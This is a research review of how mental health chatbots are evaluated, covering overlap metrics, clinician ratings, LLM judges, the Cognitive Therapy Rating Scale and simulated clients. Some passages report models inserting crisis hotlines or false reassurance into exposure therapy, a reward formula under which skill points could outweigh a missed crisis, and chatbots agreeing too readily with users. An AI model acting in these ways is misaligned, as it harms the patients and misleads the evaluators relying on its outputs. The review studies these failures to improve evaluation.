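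*Building Trust in Mental Health Chatbots* (Park, Abbasian and colleagues, 2024) compares experts' safety scores for chatbot answers with scores from 15 automatic methods. The researchers wrote 100 questions that someone in difficulty might ask a chatbot, for example about panic attacks, grief or thoughts of self-harm, and an ideal reply to each. GPT-3.5-turbo answered the questions, and mental health experts scored the answers from 1 to 10 on five aspects of safety. Twelve of the automatic methods used LLM judges with different instructions. Two converted the answer and the ideal reply into vectors and measured their similarity. The last was an agent, a language model that searched health websites before scoring. The researchers did not test BLEU or ROUGE.

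Park and colleagues report a mean absolute error for each method, which normally means the average difference between the method's score and the experts' score for the same answer. The agent had the lowest error, at 0.31. The two vector methods had errors of 0.63 and 1.03, and the LLM judges had errors between 1.43 and 3.14.

Despite their name, these errors appear to be differences between two averages, so scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low. For 14 of the 15 methods, the error equals the method's average score minus about 6.67. The better vector method, for example, averaged 7.30 and had an error of 0.63, and the worst judge averaged 9.81 and had an error of 3.14. A program that gave every answer 6.67 would have an error of zero but would never detect a dangerous answer. The study's significance tests also compare averages, so they can't show whether a method identified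 the same weak answers as the experts.

The researchers' charts of individual answers are more informative. Park and colleagues report that every method except the agent overrated the answers that experts had scored low. A safety check most needs to catch those answers, so this is a serious fault in both the vector methods and the judges.

The experts also disagreed with one another. The three whose scores appear in the paper gave averages of 7.2, 5.0 and 1.6 on whether the chatbot consistently told people with life-threatening symptoms to get immediate help. Park and colleagues attribute this to different readings of the criteria and plan clearer instructions. Until raters agree more closely, a low correlation between a metric and their ratings could partly reflect disagreement among the raters.

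### Whether the reference reply deserves imitation

BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore give higher scores to text that is closer to a counsellor's reply, which is useful only if that reply is good. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, tested this on Counsel Chat, a collection of questions the public posted online, with answers from licensed therapists. Raghavaraju and colleagues used therapists' answers from the same collection as references for BLEU and ROUGE-L.

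Wang and colleagues drew 90 questions and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They recruited 150 American adults through a crowd-work website and 23 licensed therapists. Each participant rated both answers to three questions on clarity, support, respect, overall appeal, and whether the answer addressed the question. The therapists also rated whether the answers were professionally acceptable. The researchers didn't tell participants beforehand that AI might have written some of the answers.

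The public rated the models' answers higher on all five qualities for all three models. Every p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real preference, was below one in ten million. The therapists also favoured all three models on all six of their qualities, with p-values from 0.0003 to 0.045, but only three of those 18 results were below the threshold of 0.001 that the researchers used to allow for multiple tests.

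The size of the preference is harder to judge because Wang and colleagues report p-values for the ratings but not average differences. A p-value depends on the number of ratings as well as the size of the difference. Members of the public gave about 150 pairs of ratings for each model, so a moderate but consistent preference among them could produce very small p-values. Therapists gave only 23 pairs for each model.

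Even a modest preference for ChatGPT's answers is a reason to doubt that these metrics measure what people like. A chatbot that copied the Counsel Chat therapists word for word would get a perfect BLEU score, but this evidence suggests people would like its answers less than ChatGPT's.

Forum posts may be a poor sample of what therapists can do. Wang and colleagues note that the posts vary in quality and that the therapists weren't writing to their own patients. This doesn't justify using BLEU, however, because developers use these posts as references. Researchers can avoid the problem by rating the human reply alongside the chatbots' replies. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), three experts with psychiatric training rated ten replies in each of 1,000 conversations, nine from models and one from a human. The researchers used the human reply as a baseline, not as the correct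 answer.

A more serious objection is that the raters may have rewarded length and polish. The models' answers were much longer than the therapists'. The effect sizes that Wang and colleagues report imply that a randomly chosen answer from ChatGPT or Llama would be longer than a randomly chosen therapist's answer about 98% of the time, and one from Gemini 83% of the time. The models also used a wider vocabulary and a more positive tone. The statistical analysis adjusted for the raters' age, education and experience of therapy, among other things, but not for answer length.

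However, a longer answer may contain more useful advice, so length can't be dismissed as a distraction. The therapists' answers were easier to read according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length, yet participants found the models' answers clearer. Measuring how much of the preference comes from length would require a new comparison using answers of similar length, as in *FEEL*.

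Despite these ratings, about three quarters of the public said they would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists were extremely unlikely to recommend a chatbot for the kind of advice given in therapy. Ratings of whole sessions were less one-sided. In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), three licensed psychologists compared 27 sessions led by human peer counsellors with 27 led by language models and saw strengths in both. The models had trouble telling clinically important disclosures from less relevant ones, a problem that has little chance to appear in a single answer.

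If raters overvalue polish, a low correlation with their ratings is weaker evidence against a metric. But a BLEU score measured against a forum post would still need other evidence to support it.

### The case for keeping the metrics

Some developers now give overlap scores a minor role. *EFT-CoT* (2026), which presents a system based on emotion-focused therapy, uses BLEU and ROUGE only to supplement ratings of the system's replies. Other developers rely more on overlap scores for practical reasons.

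Astrin, Swaid and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a system that suggests replies to volunteer counsellors at Sahar, an Israeli suicide-prevention service that handles more than 50,000 online chats a year in Hebrew and Arabic. The counsellor decides what to send. Because of the organisation's privacy rules and the sensitivity of the chats, the researchers could only evaluate the system with models on their own computers, not commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude.

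They dealt with poor references by using only sessions rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for effectiveness. This is an improvement on unselected forum posts. However, the counsellors rated their own chats, and each rating covers a whole session, so a clumsy message in a good chat still counts as a reference reply.

The researchers made CARE by training Google's Gemma model further on 800 of these sessions in each language. They compared it with three general models, using about 3,000 test replies per language. To measure perplexity, they trained a small language model only on messages from Sahar's counsellors, so a low score means a reply resembles the way those counsellors write.

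| | BLEU, Hebrew | Perplexity, Hebrew | BLEU, Arabic | Perplexity, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.1 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama | 2.1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen | 0.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 6.8 |
| CARE | 6.1 | 3.3 | 20.4 | 2.6 |

CARE came first on every measure, so the training taught it to write more like Sahar's counsellors. The metrics are much less useful for choosing among the other three models. In Hebrew, Llama scored best of these on BLEU but worst on perplexity.

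Set phrases may also partly explain the high BLEU score in Arabic. CARE scored 0.33 for shared single words and 0.24 for shared word pairs, so most of the overlap came in runs of words. Greetings and other standard messages would produce that pattern. If they account for much of the score, it is weak evidence of how CARE responds to someone describing a plan to die.

Saving time is a strong argument for automatic scoring. The four systems together produced more than 24,000 test replies. At a minute each, one person would need about 400 hours to rate them all, and would have to start again after every change to the model. A formula takes minutes. It also gives the same replies the same score as long as the settings stay the same, whereas Park and colleagues' experts differed by more than five points on one question.

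Privacy rules out sending chats to an outside company, but it doesn't rule out running a judge model locally or having Sahar's own staff rate replies. Astrin and colleagues already used a local copy of Gemma to label counsellors' messages by type of support, and clinicians already monitor Sahar's chats. Astrin and colleagues acknowledge that similar wording is no substitute for clinical effectiveness, and they call for ratings by practising counsellors.

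Sahar's clinicians could start by rating just 200 of the test replies. At a minute each, this would take one person less than four hours. The researchers could then calculate how well BLEU and perplexity agree with the ratings and decide whether the scores for the other 24,000 replies are worth using.

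## Ratings of conversations by clinicians and by language models

Researchers who test BLEU or a similar metric use people's ratings as the standard. These ratings are also measurements, so their value as evidence depends on what the raters scored, what scale they used, how many raters there were and how well they agreed.

### What goes into a rating

To rate the chatbot's reply to the man who lost his job, a researcher picks a dimension, such as empathy, and a scale, perhaps 1 to 5. Good scales have anchors, which are short descriptions of what each score means. Without them, one rater might give a 3 for naming the man's feeling, while another gives a 3 only if the reply shows some grasp of what the job meant to him. The researcher also has to choose whether to rate one reply or a whole session.

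Raters will still disagree, and researchers express how much with a reliability coefficient. It estimates the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between conversations, as opposed to differences between raters or chance. Averaging over several raters helps because their errors partly cancel out. If one rater has reliability *r*, and the raters err independently, the average of *k* raters has reliability

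k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) asked 15 counselling experts to rate 18 sessions in Japanese, in which one language model played the counsellor and another the client. Four of their five scales came from an instrument for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a client's own reasons to change. They wrote the fifth, a rating of overall quality, themselves. On four of the five scales, a single expert's reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26, so with one expert per session most of the variation in ratings would have been noise. Eight to ten experts rated each session, and by the Spearman-Brown formula the average of nine experts' ratings has a reliability of about 0.69 to 0.76.

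Reliability was 0.03 on the remaining scale, which measured how well the counsellor softened the client's arguments against change. The simulated clients rarely argued against change, so the experts had little to rate.

The raters' experience can reverse a result. In *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy*, two groups rated transcripts without being told whether a person or an AI had led the session. Skilled raters reliably identified the AI and disliked it, while unskilled raters could not reliably identify it and preferred the sessions it led.

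### Home-made scales

Many developers write their own rating dimensions, typically fluency, helpfulness or empathy. These are quick to explain and fit any chatbot, but two teams seldom mean the same thing by them. *CARE-MH* sorted the dimensions of three published benchmarks into 17 kinds, and only empathy appeared in all three.

They also compared three dimensions that all roughly concern how well a reply fits the user's problem. Among ten mostly older models, one version of Mixtral came fifth on specificity, second on relevance and third on active listening. The best and worst models were the same on all three. The choice of dimension therefore mattered most for ranking the models in between, where a developer choosing between two decent versions needs help.

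General dimensions such as empathy can also miss replies that are warm but bad treatment. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress, patients recount the traumatic memory and stay with the distress, so a therapist who calms them too quickly undoes the exercise. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, gave four language models 250 scenarios from this treatment and had three LLM judges score the replies. All four models scored about 0.91 to 1.00 for acknowledging the patient's feelings. But in the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness, because they calmed the patient, offered false reassurance or inserted crisis hotline numbers into the exercise.

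### The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale

Clinical psychologists have instruments for rating therapy conversations, because supervisors need to assess trainees. The best known for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck described in a 1980 manual. A trained rater reviews a session and scores the therapist on 11 items.

| Item | What the rater looks for |
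|---|---|
| Agenda | Therapist and client agree on problems to work on |
| Feedback | The therapist checks what the client understood and how they feel about the session |
| Understanding | The therapist grasps what the client says and implies |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | Warmth, concern, confidence, genuineness and professionalism |
| Collaboration | The client takes an active part |
| Pacing | The therapist uses the time efficiently |
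| Guided discovery | Questions help the client reach their own conclusions |
| Focus | The session deals with the thoughts and behaviours behind the problem |
| Strategy for change | The therapist chooses suitable techniques |
| Application of techniques | The therapist uses them skilfully |
| Homework | The client leaves with tasks for the coming week |

Each item is scored from 0 to 6. The scale has written descriptions for 0, 2, 4 and 6, and a rater who hesitates between two of them gives the odd score in between. On the agenda item, a therapist who sets no agenda gets 0, and one who sets a vague or incomplete agenda gets 2. A 4 requires an agenda that satisfies both therapist and patient and names specific problems, such as anxiety at work. For a 6, the therapist must also fit the agenda to the available time, set priorities and follow it. The maximum total is 66, and the usual threshold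 for competence is 40, or about 3.6 per item.

The scale measures something narrower than good support. If a chatbot answered the man kindly for an hour but the two never agreed on a problem to work on, it would get 0 for agenda and probably 0 for homework, even if he only wanted company.

The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* describes a study that used the scale to compare a human therapist with an older version of ChatGPT. Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees scored one transcript from each. Twenty-nine percent rated the human as highly effective, and fewer than 10% gave ChatGPT that rating. Because the study used only one transcript from each, another therapist or another run of ChatGPT might have changed the result.

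### TherapyGym

Scoring sessions by hand is slow. Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues (2021) were working on automatic scoring before LLM judges became common, in *Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions*. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) built an LLM judge that applies the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale and checked it against clinicians.

Huang and colleagues first generated 116 conversations. OpenAI's o3-mini played a patient, using a written profile of the person's history, beliefs and current problem. One of seven language models played the therapist, with brief instructions to act as a professional CBT therapist. Each side wrote five messages, which the researchers equate with 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy.

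Two CBT-trained practitioners, both co-authors of the paper, then scored the conversations without knowing which model had played the therapist. They gave a score for each of the 11 skills and marked four safety failures as present or absent:

- giving medical opinions or advice on medication
- failing to address a crisis or imminent risk
- failing to address abuse
- failing to address serious difficulty in daily functioning

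Both practitioners scored about a fifth of the conversations so that Huang and colleagues could check how closely their scores agreed. Each of the remaining conversations had only one rater.

Huang and colleagues tested three language models as judges. Each model received a whole conversation and the scale with its descriptions, with or without example sentences for each skill, and returned 11 skill scores and four safety flags. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the examples came closest to the practitioners' ratings, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.56. The average covers nine skills because the researchers had dropped guided discovery and application of techniques, on which the practitioners agreed too little.

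The judge did less well at flagging safety failures. Where there were enough cases to test, it caught about 90% of the failures that practitioners had marked, but its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was 0.55. These figures imply that only about four in ten of its flags were correct. That may be acceptable for a filter that passes conversations to a clinician, but the number of flags would greatly overestimate how often a chatbot fails.

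Huang and colleagues also ran a judge based on the same model on 133 human-led sessions labeled as high or low quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gave the high-quality sessions an average score of 0.41 and the low-quality ones 0.13. A randomly chosen high-quality session scored higher than a randomly chosen low-quality one about 93% of the time, which is good evidence that the judge is useful beyond simulated conversations.

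However, separating good sessions from bad ones is easier than ranking decent ones, and *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* describes the labels as coarse. The sessions were also motivational interviewing, not CBT, which probably explains why even the good ones averaged only about 2.5 out of 6, with less than 1 each for agenda and homework.

### Why 0.56 and 0.59 are different kinds of number

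Huang and colleagues compare their judge's 0.56 with 0.59, the reliability that a 1986 study reported for human raters using the same scale on human therapists. The two numbers measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that the judge is about as good as a person.

The 0.56 is an average of rank correlations, which depend on the order of the scores and not on how high they are. If a practitioner gives three conversations 1, 2 and 3, and the judge gives them 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is 1, although the practitioner rated all three as poor and the judge rated all three as good.

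The 0.59 is a reliability coefficient, so it measures how consistently people rate sessions, not how closely a program's ratings match theirs. It also depends on the sample, because raters agree more easily about a mix of very bad and excellent sessions than about similar ones. A coefficient from human therapists in 1986 is therefore a poor benchmark for chatbots that exchange five messages with a simulated patient.

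A better comparison for the judge is how well the practitioners in TherapyGym agreed with each other. Their rank correlation averaged 0.58 over all 11 skills, and 0.61 over the nine skills used to calculate the judge's 0.56. The judge therefore agreed with a practitioner almost as well as the other practitioner did.

That is a good result, with some reservations. The practitioners overlapped on only about 23 conversations, and a correlation of 0.6 from 23 cases is compatible with a true value from about 0.25 to 0.8. The judge's set-up was the best of six that the researchers tried on the same conversations, which makes its results look slightly better than they should. On agenda, its correlation was only 0.30, compared with 0.58 between the practitioners.

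A judge could agree with a practitioner more closely than a second practitioner does. Errors by both practitioners lower the correlation between their ratings, which is 0.61. A perfect judge would make no errors, so its ratings would correlate with one practitioner's at about the square root of 0.61, or 0.78.

Suhas and colleagues cite VERA-MH, a safety test for mental health chatbots, in which an LLM judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus more closely (0.81) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.77). This is possible because a consensus contains less error than one clinician's opinion.

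Agreement also varies with what the model scores. *Empirical Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) compared a language model's scores of therapy sessions with human annotations and found agreement from 0.45 to 0.81, highest for rapport.

### Judges that agree on order but not on level

Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, built a talking avatar for use under a clinician's supervision. It draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, which is related to CBT and encourages people to make room for difficult feelings and act on their values. To test its replies, they took moments of strong emotion from transcripts of real therapy sessions in German. Eleven professionals read ten such moments, each with the therapist's actual reply and one from GPT-5.2, and rated both replies without knowing which was which. An LLM judge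 based on o3-mini rated the same replies. Most ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Professionals | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists' replies, overall | 3.52 | 4.47 |
| GPT-5.2's replies, overall | 5.30 | 6.65 |

Correlations between the judge's and the professionals' ratings ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 across the five dimensions. Kamber and colleagues conclude that the judge's absolute scores are too high but that the judge is reliable for comparing systems.

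The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. Judging by the p-values, each correlation probably covers all 20 replies, ten from therapists and ten from GPT-5.2, and the professionals rated the two sources very differently. If the professionals had rated every GPT-5.2 reply above every therapist's reply, a judge that could only tell the sources apart would have reached a correlation of 0.87. Kamber and colleagues would need correlations within each source to show that the judge can also tell a good GPT-5.2 reply from a weaker one.

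On one dimension, the absence of counterproductive elements, the language model judge gave all ten GPT-5.2 replies the maximum of 7, while the professionals' average was 5.10. The judge's scores did not reflect any flaws that the professionals noticed in those replies.

Kiuchi and colleagues tested four newer models as judges, each scoring every session three times. All four rated overall quality above the expert panel, by between 1.2 and 1.9 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Two sets of sessions also test whether the judges ranked them in the same order as the panel. GPT-4-turbo played the counsellor in both, with a minimal instruction in one set and, in the other, a step-by-step procedure that required two reflections on what the client had said before each question. The table gives the average ratings of overall quality.

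| | Minimal instruction | Step-by-step procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 |

The experts clearly preferred the step-by-step sessions. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 rated the other sessions higher, Claude Opus 4.8 rated the two kinds almost equally, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the step-by-step sessions higher, by a small margin. A developer who relied on GPT-5.5's overall score would have kept the version the experts liked less.

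There were only six sessions of each kind. The judges did much better on narrower questions than on overall quality, a scale that Kiuchi and colleagues had written themselves. All four judges, like the experts, rated the step-by-step sessions higher on empathy and on partnership with the client. In their written reasons, the judges often praised a respectful tone, tidy structure and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts criticised shallow reflection and directive advice.

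Run-to-run reliability was as high as 0.96 on some scales, but repeating the scoring would not have exposed a bias toward tidy sessions, because the bias would affect the scores in every run.

### Changing the judge

Researchers who use commercial models as judges have to replace them when the models are withdrawn. *CARE-MH* encountered this problem when reproducing MentalChat16K, one of its three benchmarks, because the original judges were no longer available. It used newer models from the same two companies to score identical replies. GPT-4.1 gave lower scores than GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave lower scores than Gemini Pro, on nearly every dimension. Empathy, active listening and holistic understanding fell most, and safety changed less. A drop in a chatbot's empathy score from one year to the next may therefore be due to a change of judge.

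Current language-model judges also differ from one another. On another of the benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged unlicensed medical advice in 26% of the replies from a small Llama model, while Llama 3.3 flagged it in 1%. The judges mostly agreed on which chatbots were better overall, but *CARE-MH* compares the judges only with each other, and they could all share a preference that clinicians don't have.

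This was a particular concern for Huang and colleagues because they used their judge to train a chatbot. A small model, Qwen3-4B, talked with simulated patients, and the training reinforced whatever the judge scored highly. According to the published formula, one extra point on a single skill added 0.17 to the reward, while a safety flag subtracted 0.1, so a one-point gain in agenda-setting could outweigh the penalty for missing a crisis.

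The practitioners' average score for the model still rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the rate at which they found that it had missed a crisis fell from 0.5 to 0.2. An outside clinician who rated ten sessions from before training and ten from after, without knowing which were which, also saw a large improvement.

Huang and colleagues then had three judges score the same 30 conversations from before training and 30 from after it.

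| Judge | Average, before | Average, after | Pacing, before | Pacing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.82 |

All three judges rated the trained model much better overall than the untrained one, although training used only Claude's scores. But o3-mini rated the untrained model's pacing as excellent and Claude rated it as poor, so a pacing score such as 0.88 means little unless the judge is named.

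The researchers also tested whether CBT vocabulary alone could raise the judge's scores. They rewrote two or three of the therapist's messages in each of 320 conversations to include more CBT terms without improving the content. The number of CBT terms more than tripled, but the average score stayed at 0.23. This rules out one way to inflate the score, though a model in training may learn others that its developers did not think to test.

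### Live sessions with people

Most of these studies scored isolated replies or conversations between programs, but in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026), 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress each had one live CBT session with a chatbot. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the sessions lasted 30 minutes and averaged 49 messages, and that trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale.

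The chatbot reached the threshold of 40 points in 30 of the 65 sessions. Herbener and colleagues also pooled earlier studies that had scored human therapists on the same scale. The therapists averaged 40.3 and the chatbot, after adjustment, 38.1, an effect size of about 0.3 in the therapists' favour. In a comparison with only the six highest-quality studies, the effect size fell to 0.08 and was not statistically significant. The chatbot was stronger than the therapists on general skills such as empathy, and weaker on CBT-specific techniques such as identifying key beliefs and adapting the method to the person.

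This comparison is indirect because the therapists' scores came from other studies, with different clients and raters. The raters in this study also knew they were scoring a chatbot, and they worked from text, although the scale was designed for recordings in which a rater can hear the therapist's voice.

Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, avoided several of these problems. Their company, Limbic, makes software that adds clinical reasoning to general language models. They randomly assigned 227 participants to a live session with a language model, a language model with Limbic's software or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians scored anonymised transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. Language models with Limbic's software scored higher than the therapists,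 and 43% higher on average than the language models alone.

The side-by-side design makes this stronger evidence than the pooled comparison, but Limbic has an interest in the result. Anonymising the transcripts may also not have hidden their source, because skilled raters can recognise an AI therapist by its style.

### What a high rating establishes

A high score from clinicians on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale shows that the chatbot's replies resemble competent CBT. These ratings are more informative than word overlap with one counsellor's reply, and they can identify a chatbot that comforts people without working on their problems. A high score from an LLM judge supports the same conclusion less directly, and only to the extent that the judge has been checked against clinicians on the same kind of conversation.

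How closely a conversation resembles competent therapy can overstate or understate how much it helps someone. In Kamber and colleagues' test, therapists' replies scored 3.52 out of 7, although they came from a study in which the treatment had been highly effective. Kamber and colleagues point out that therapists use brief remarks and body language that convey little in a transcript, and that their system's replies may have scored higher because they were longer. In Limbic's trial, clinicians preferred the AI to the therapists, but participants' own ratings showed no significant difference.

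Studies need to measure both ratings and recovery to show whether ratings predict recovery. Herbener told Dolan that effectiveness probably also depends on the client's expectations and on the relationship, and that nobody yet knows whether warmth from a machine has the same effect as warmth from a person. He also thinks chatbots may need new scales that cover faults typical of language models, such as agreeing too readily with the user. A client who believes that everyone despises him may need someone to question the belief, but a chatbot that warmly accepts it could still be rated highly for empathy.

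## Tests with simulated clients

Clinicians and LLM judges need conversations to rate a chatbot. People with depression are hard to recruit for these conversations, partly because low energy and lack of motivation are symptoms. An untested chatbot could also harm them. Many developers therefore use simulated clients, which are language models playing people who seek help.

The developer writes a client profile describing a person's history, symptoms, beliefs and way of talking. A language model receives the profile with an instruction to play that person, and exchanges messages with the chatbot until the session ends or reaches a set limit. Clinicians or an LLM judge can then rate the transcript, or the simulated client can fill in a questionnaire. In *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (2024), an early example of the questionnaire approach, the model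 received the profile, the conversation and the questionnaire's items, and answered as the client. Some researchers also give the simulated client the questionnaire before the conversation and treat the change in score as the chatbot's effect.

### Psychotherapists' ratings of simulated sessions

In *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2025) tested Cady, a chatbot for young people with depression. Cady ran the first session of behavioural activation, a treatment in which people plan enjoyable or meaningful activities to counter withdrawal.

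The researchers started from five case descriptions of patients aged 15 to 29 in a university clinic's training materials. They wrote mild, moderate and severe versions of each and varied traits such as openness to suggestions and attitude to chatbots, which gave 2,112 possible clients. GPT-4o played the clients and also powered Cady. Each simulated client filled in the PHQ-9, and the researchers discarded any whose score did not match the severity in its profile. They drew 48 of the rest, with one dialogue each, because their ten psychotherapists did not have time to assess more. Eight of the ten were still completing their clinical training.

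The therapists gave the chatbot's behavioural activation an average of 4.94 out of 7, and 44 of the 48 dialogues got the top mark for safety. But they found that in three dialogues the chatbot never discussed what might get in the way of the plan, and in three it left out the phase on rewards. It also recommended an evening nap to a client who, one therapist thought, would probably stay in bed. The researchers rewrote the instructions for the two weakest phases but had not yet tested the new version.

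The therapists found the simulated clients only moderately realistic (3.75 out of 7) and rather easy to work with (5.77). Their main complaint was that the clients accepted suggestions too readily. One therapist said that real patients usually begin by saying they can't find anything good. Clients with a negative attitude to chatbots seemed more authentic than those with a positive one (4.16 against 3.30).

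Each therapist rated three to six dialogues, so most dialogues can have had only one rater. In Kiuchi and colleagues' study, a single expert's ratings were mostly noise, so the averages over all 48 dialogues are more trustworthy than comparisons between small groups. For example, the chatbot's score fell from 5.38 with mildly depressed clients to 4.58 with severely depressed ones, but the difference could easily be chance. Kuhlmeier and colleagues also left simulated crises for later work, so the safety ratings mostly show that the chatbot's ordinary messages were harmless.

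### Clients who agree too easily

An overly compliant simulated client can make a test useless. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 83 client profiles from real smokers' conversations with MIBot, a counselling chatbot. They had simulated smokers talk with MIBot and two other chatbots. MI-Evoke is a version of MIBot with extra guidance for drawing out a client's own reasons to change. MINA is deliberately bad and argues with clients and confronts them. The table shows how often clients ended up committing to a next step.

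| | Ordinary simulated client | Stricter simulated client |
|---|---|---|
| MINA | 89% | 0% |
| MIBot | 94% | 23% |
| MI-Evoke | 100% | 99% |

The ordinary clients had their whole profile available from the start, as in most earlier work, and they gave in to nearly every counsellor. The stricter clients, which Zhu and colleagues call Evoke-Sim, reveal a motive or a worry only when the counsellor asks for it at a suitable point. They become more resistant when the counsellor confronts them, and they leave if it keeps pressing them to commit too early.

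The client's behaviour also affected the counsellor's ratings. An LLM judge rated MINA's skill in drawing out reasons to change at 3.94 out of 5 with ordinary clients and 1.06 with stricter ones. On the overall rating, MIBot scored higher than MI-Evoke with ordinary clients (4.70 to 4.44) but lower with stricter ones (3.81 to 4.37), so a developer's choice of simulator could determine which chatbot they develop further.

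Evoke-Sim is clearly the better test, but MI-Evoke's 99% overstates how good that chatbot is, because it receives the same signals about the state of the conversation that control the simulated client. The rules also come from the theory of motivational interviewing, so the test favours counsellors who follow the theory, whether or not it is right about real smokers. According to a judge model, 47% of the stricter clients' messages contained invented facts, compared with 55% for ordinary simulated clients and 7% for real smokers.

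In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025), real smokers rated their readiness to quit before and after talking with MIBot, and a week later they reported any attempts to quit. A better check would use these reports to test whether simulated clients based on the smokers who tried to quit commit more often than the others. Zhu and colleagues did not run this test, and they say further studies must establish whether success in simulation predicts success with people.

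### Questionnaires before and after a chat

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires to test four characters on Character.AI, a site where people chat with fictional personalities. Such characters are not mental health chatbots, though people in distress use them too. The four were a demon, the Joker, a sadistic villain called Sukuna and a domineering chief executive called Alex Volkov. The study tested each in two of the site's conversation styles, Meow (quick and witty) and Roar (which adds more strategic reasoning).

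GPT-4o played three clients with depression, three with delusions and three with psychosis. Each client had eight conversations of ten rounds with every character in each style. Before and after each conversation, the clients with depression filled in the PHQ-9, those with delusions the Peters et al. Delusions Inventory (PDI), and those with psychosis a self-report version of the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS). The table gives the share of conversations after which the client's score was worse.

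| | Meow | Roar |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 34% | 45% |
| Delusions (PDI) | 92% | 95% |
| Psychosis (PANSS) | 48% | 40% |

These rates count a one-point rise as deterioration. Qiu and colleagues regard a rise of 5 points or more on the PHQ-9 as clinically meaningful, and only ten of the Roar conversations (10%) produced one. Seven of the ten were with Volkov, for whom the rate was 29%. In a later comparison, the rate for Volkov in the same style was 9%, and it fell to zero after the researchers added a safeguard program. Because the rate without the safeguard differed by a factor of three between the two tests, it is a weak basis for measuring the safeguard's effect.

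The larger problem is that Qiu and colleagues report no control, neither conversations with a harmless partner nor a repeat of the questionnaire without a conversation in between. Delusion scores worsened in at least 75% of conversations with every character, so something in the procedure probably raises them regardless of the partner. One possible cause is the program that managed the conversations, which deliberately steered them towards sensitive subjects.

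### What a simulated client's PHQ-9 score measures

The PHQ-9 asks people how often in the past two weeks they have slept badly, felt down or lost interest in things, and people answer from memory. A simulated client has no past two weeks to remember, so the language model predicts which answers would suit the person in the profile. In EmoAgent's second test, the model's input also includes the chat. If the total rises from 14 to 17, the conversation with a sadistic villain has shifted the model's most likely answers, but nobody's mood has changed.

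Ten rounds of chat also take up very little of the two weeks the questionnaire covers, so a real person's total score should hardly change between the two tests unless a bad mood affects how they remember those weeks.

When a simulated client fills in the PHQ-9, the score is in effect an LLM judge's rating of the conversation on the questionnaire's scale. The evidence that the PHQ-9 measures depression comes from people's answers, so it doesn't show that the questionnaire is valid when a model answers it. The score may still help to rank chatbots by how upsetting they are, but researchers would have to check the ranking against real users.

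The same applies when scores improve. Much of the text that models learn from describes clients who talk things through with a kind counsellor and then feel better, so a better score is a likely continuation of a kind conversation. Developers also train models to be agreeable, which may have the same effect. The studies show the pattern but not its cause. Still, most of Zhu and colleagues' ordinary clients gave in even to MINA, which suggests that the tendency is strong.

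*The Average Patient* (2026) compared the PHQ-9 answers of 17 language models with those of 41,714 American adults. The models answered from a one-line description of a person with a stated severity of depression, and the researchers matched each answer sheet with those of real people who had the same total. Two patients with the same total may have quite different symptoms, but the models spread the total over nearly every symptom. At totals from 15 to 24, they answered "not at all" to at most 4.5% of the questions, compared with 10–15% for real people.

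Models playing a mildly depressed person also scored too high on the PHQ-9, with a median total of 12, when the range for mild depression is 5 to 9. Kuhlmeier and colleagues' rule of discarding clients with the wrong PHQ-9 score guards against this. It is a sensible use of the questionnaire because it only checks whether the model has followed its instructions.

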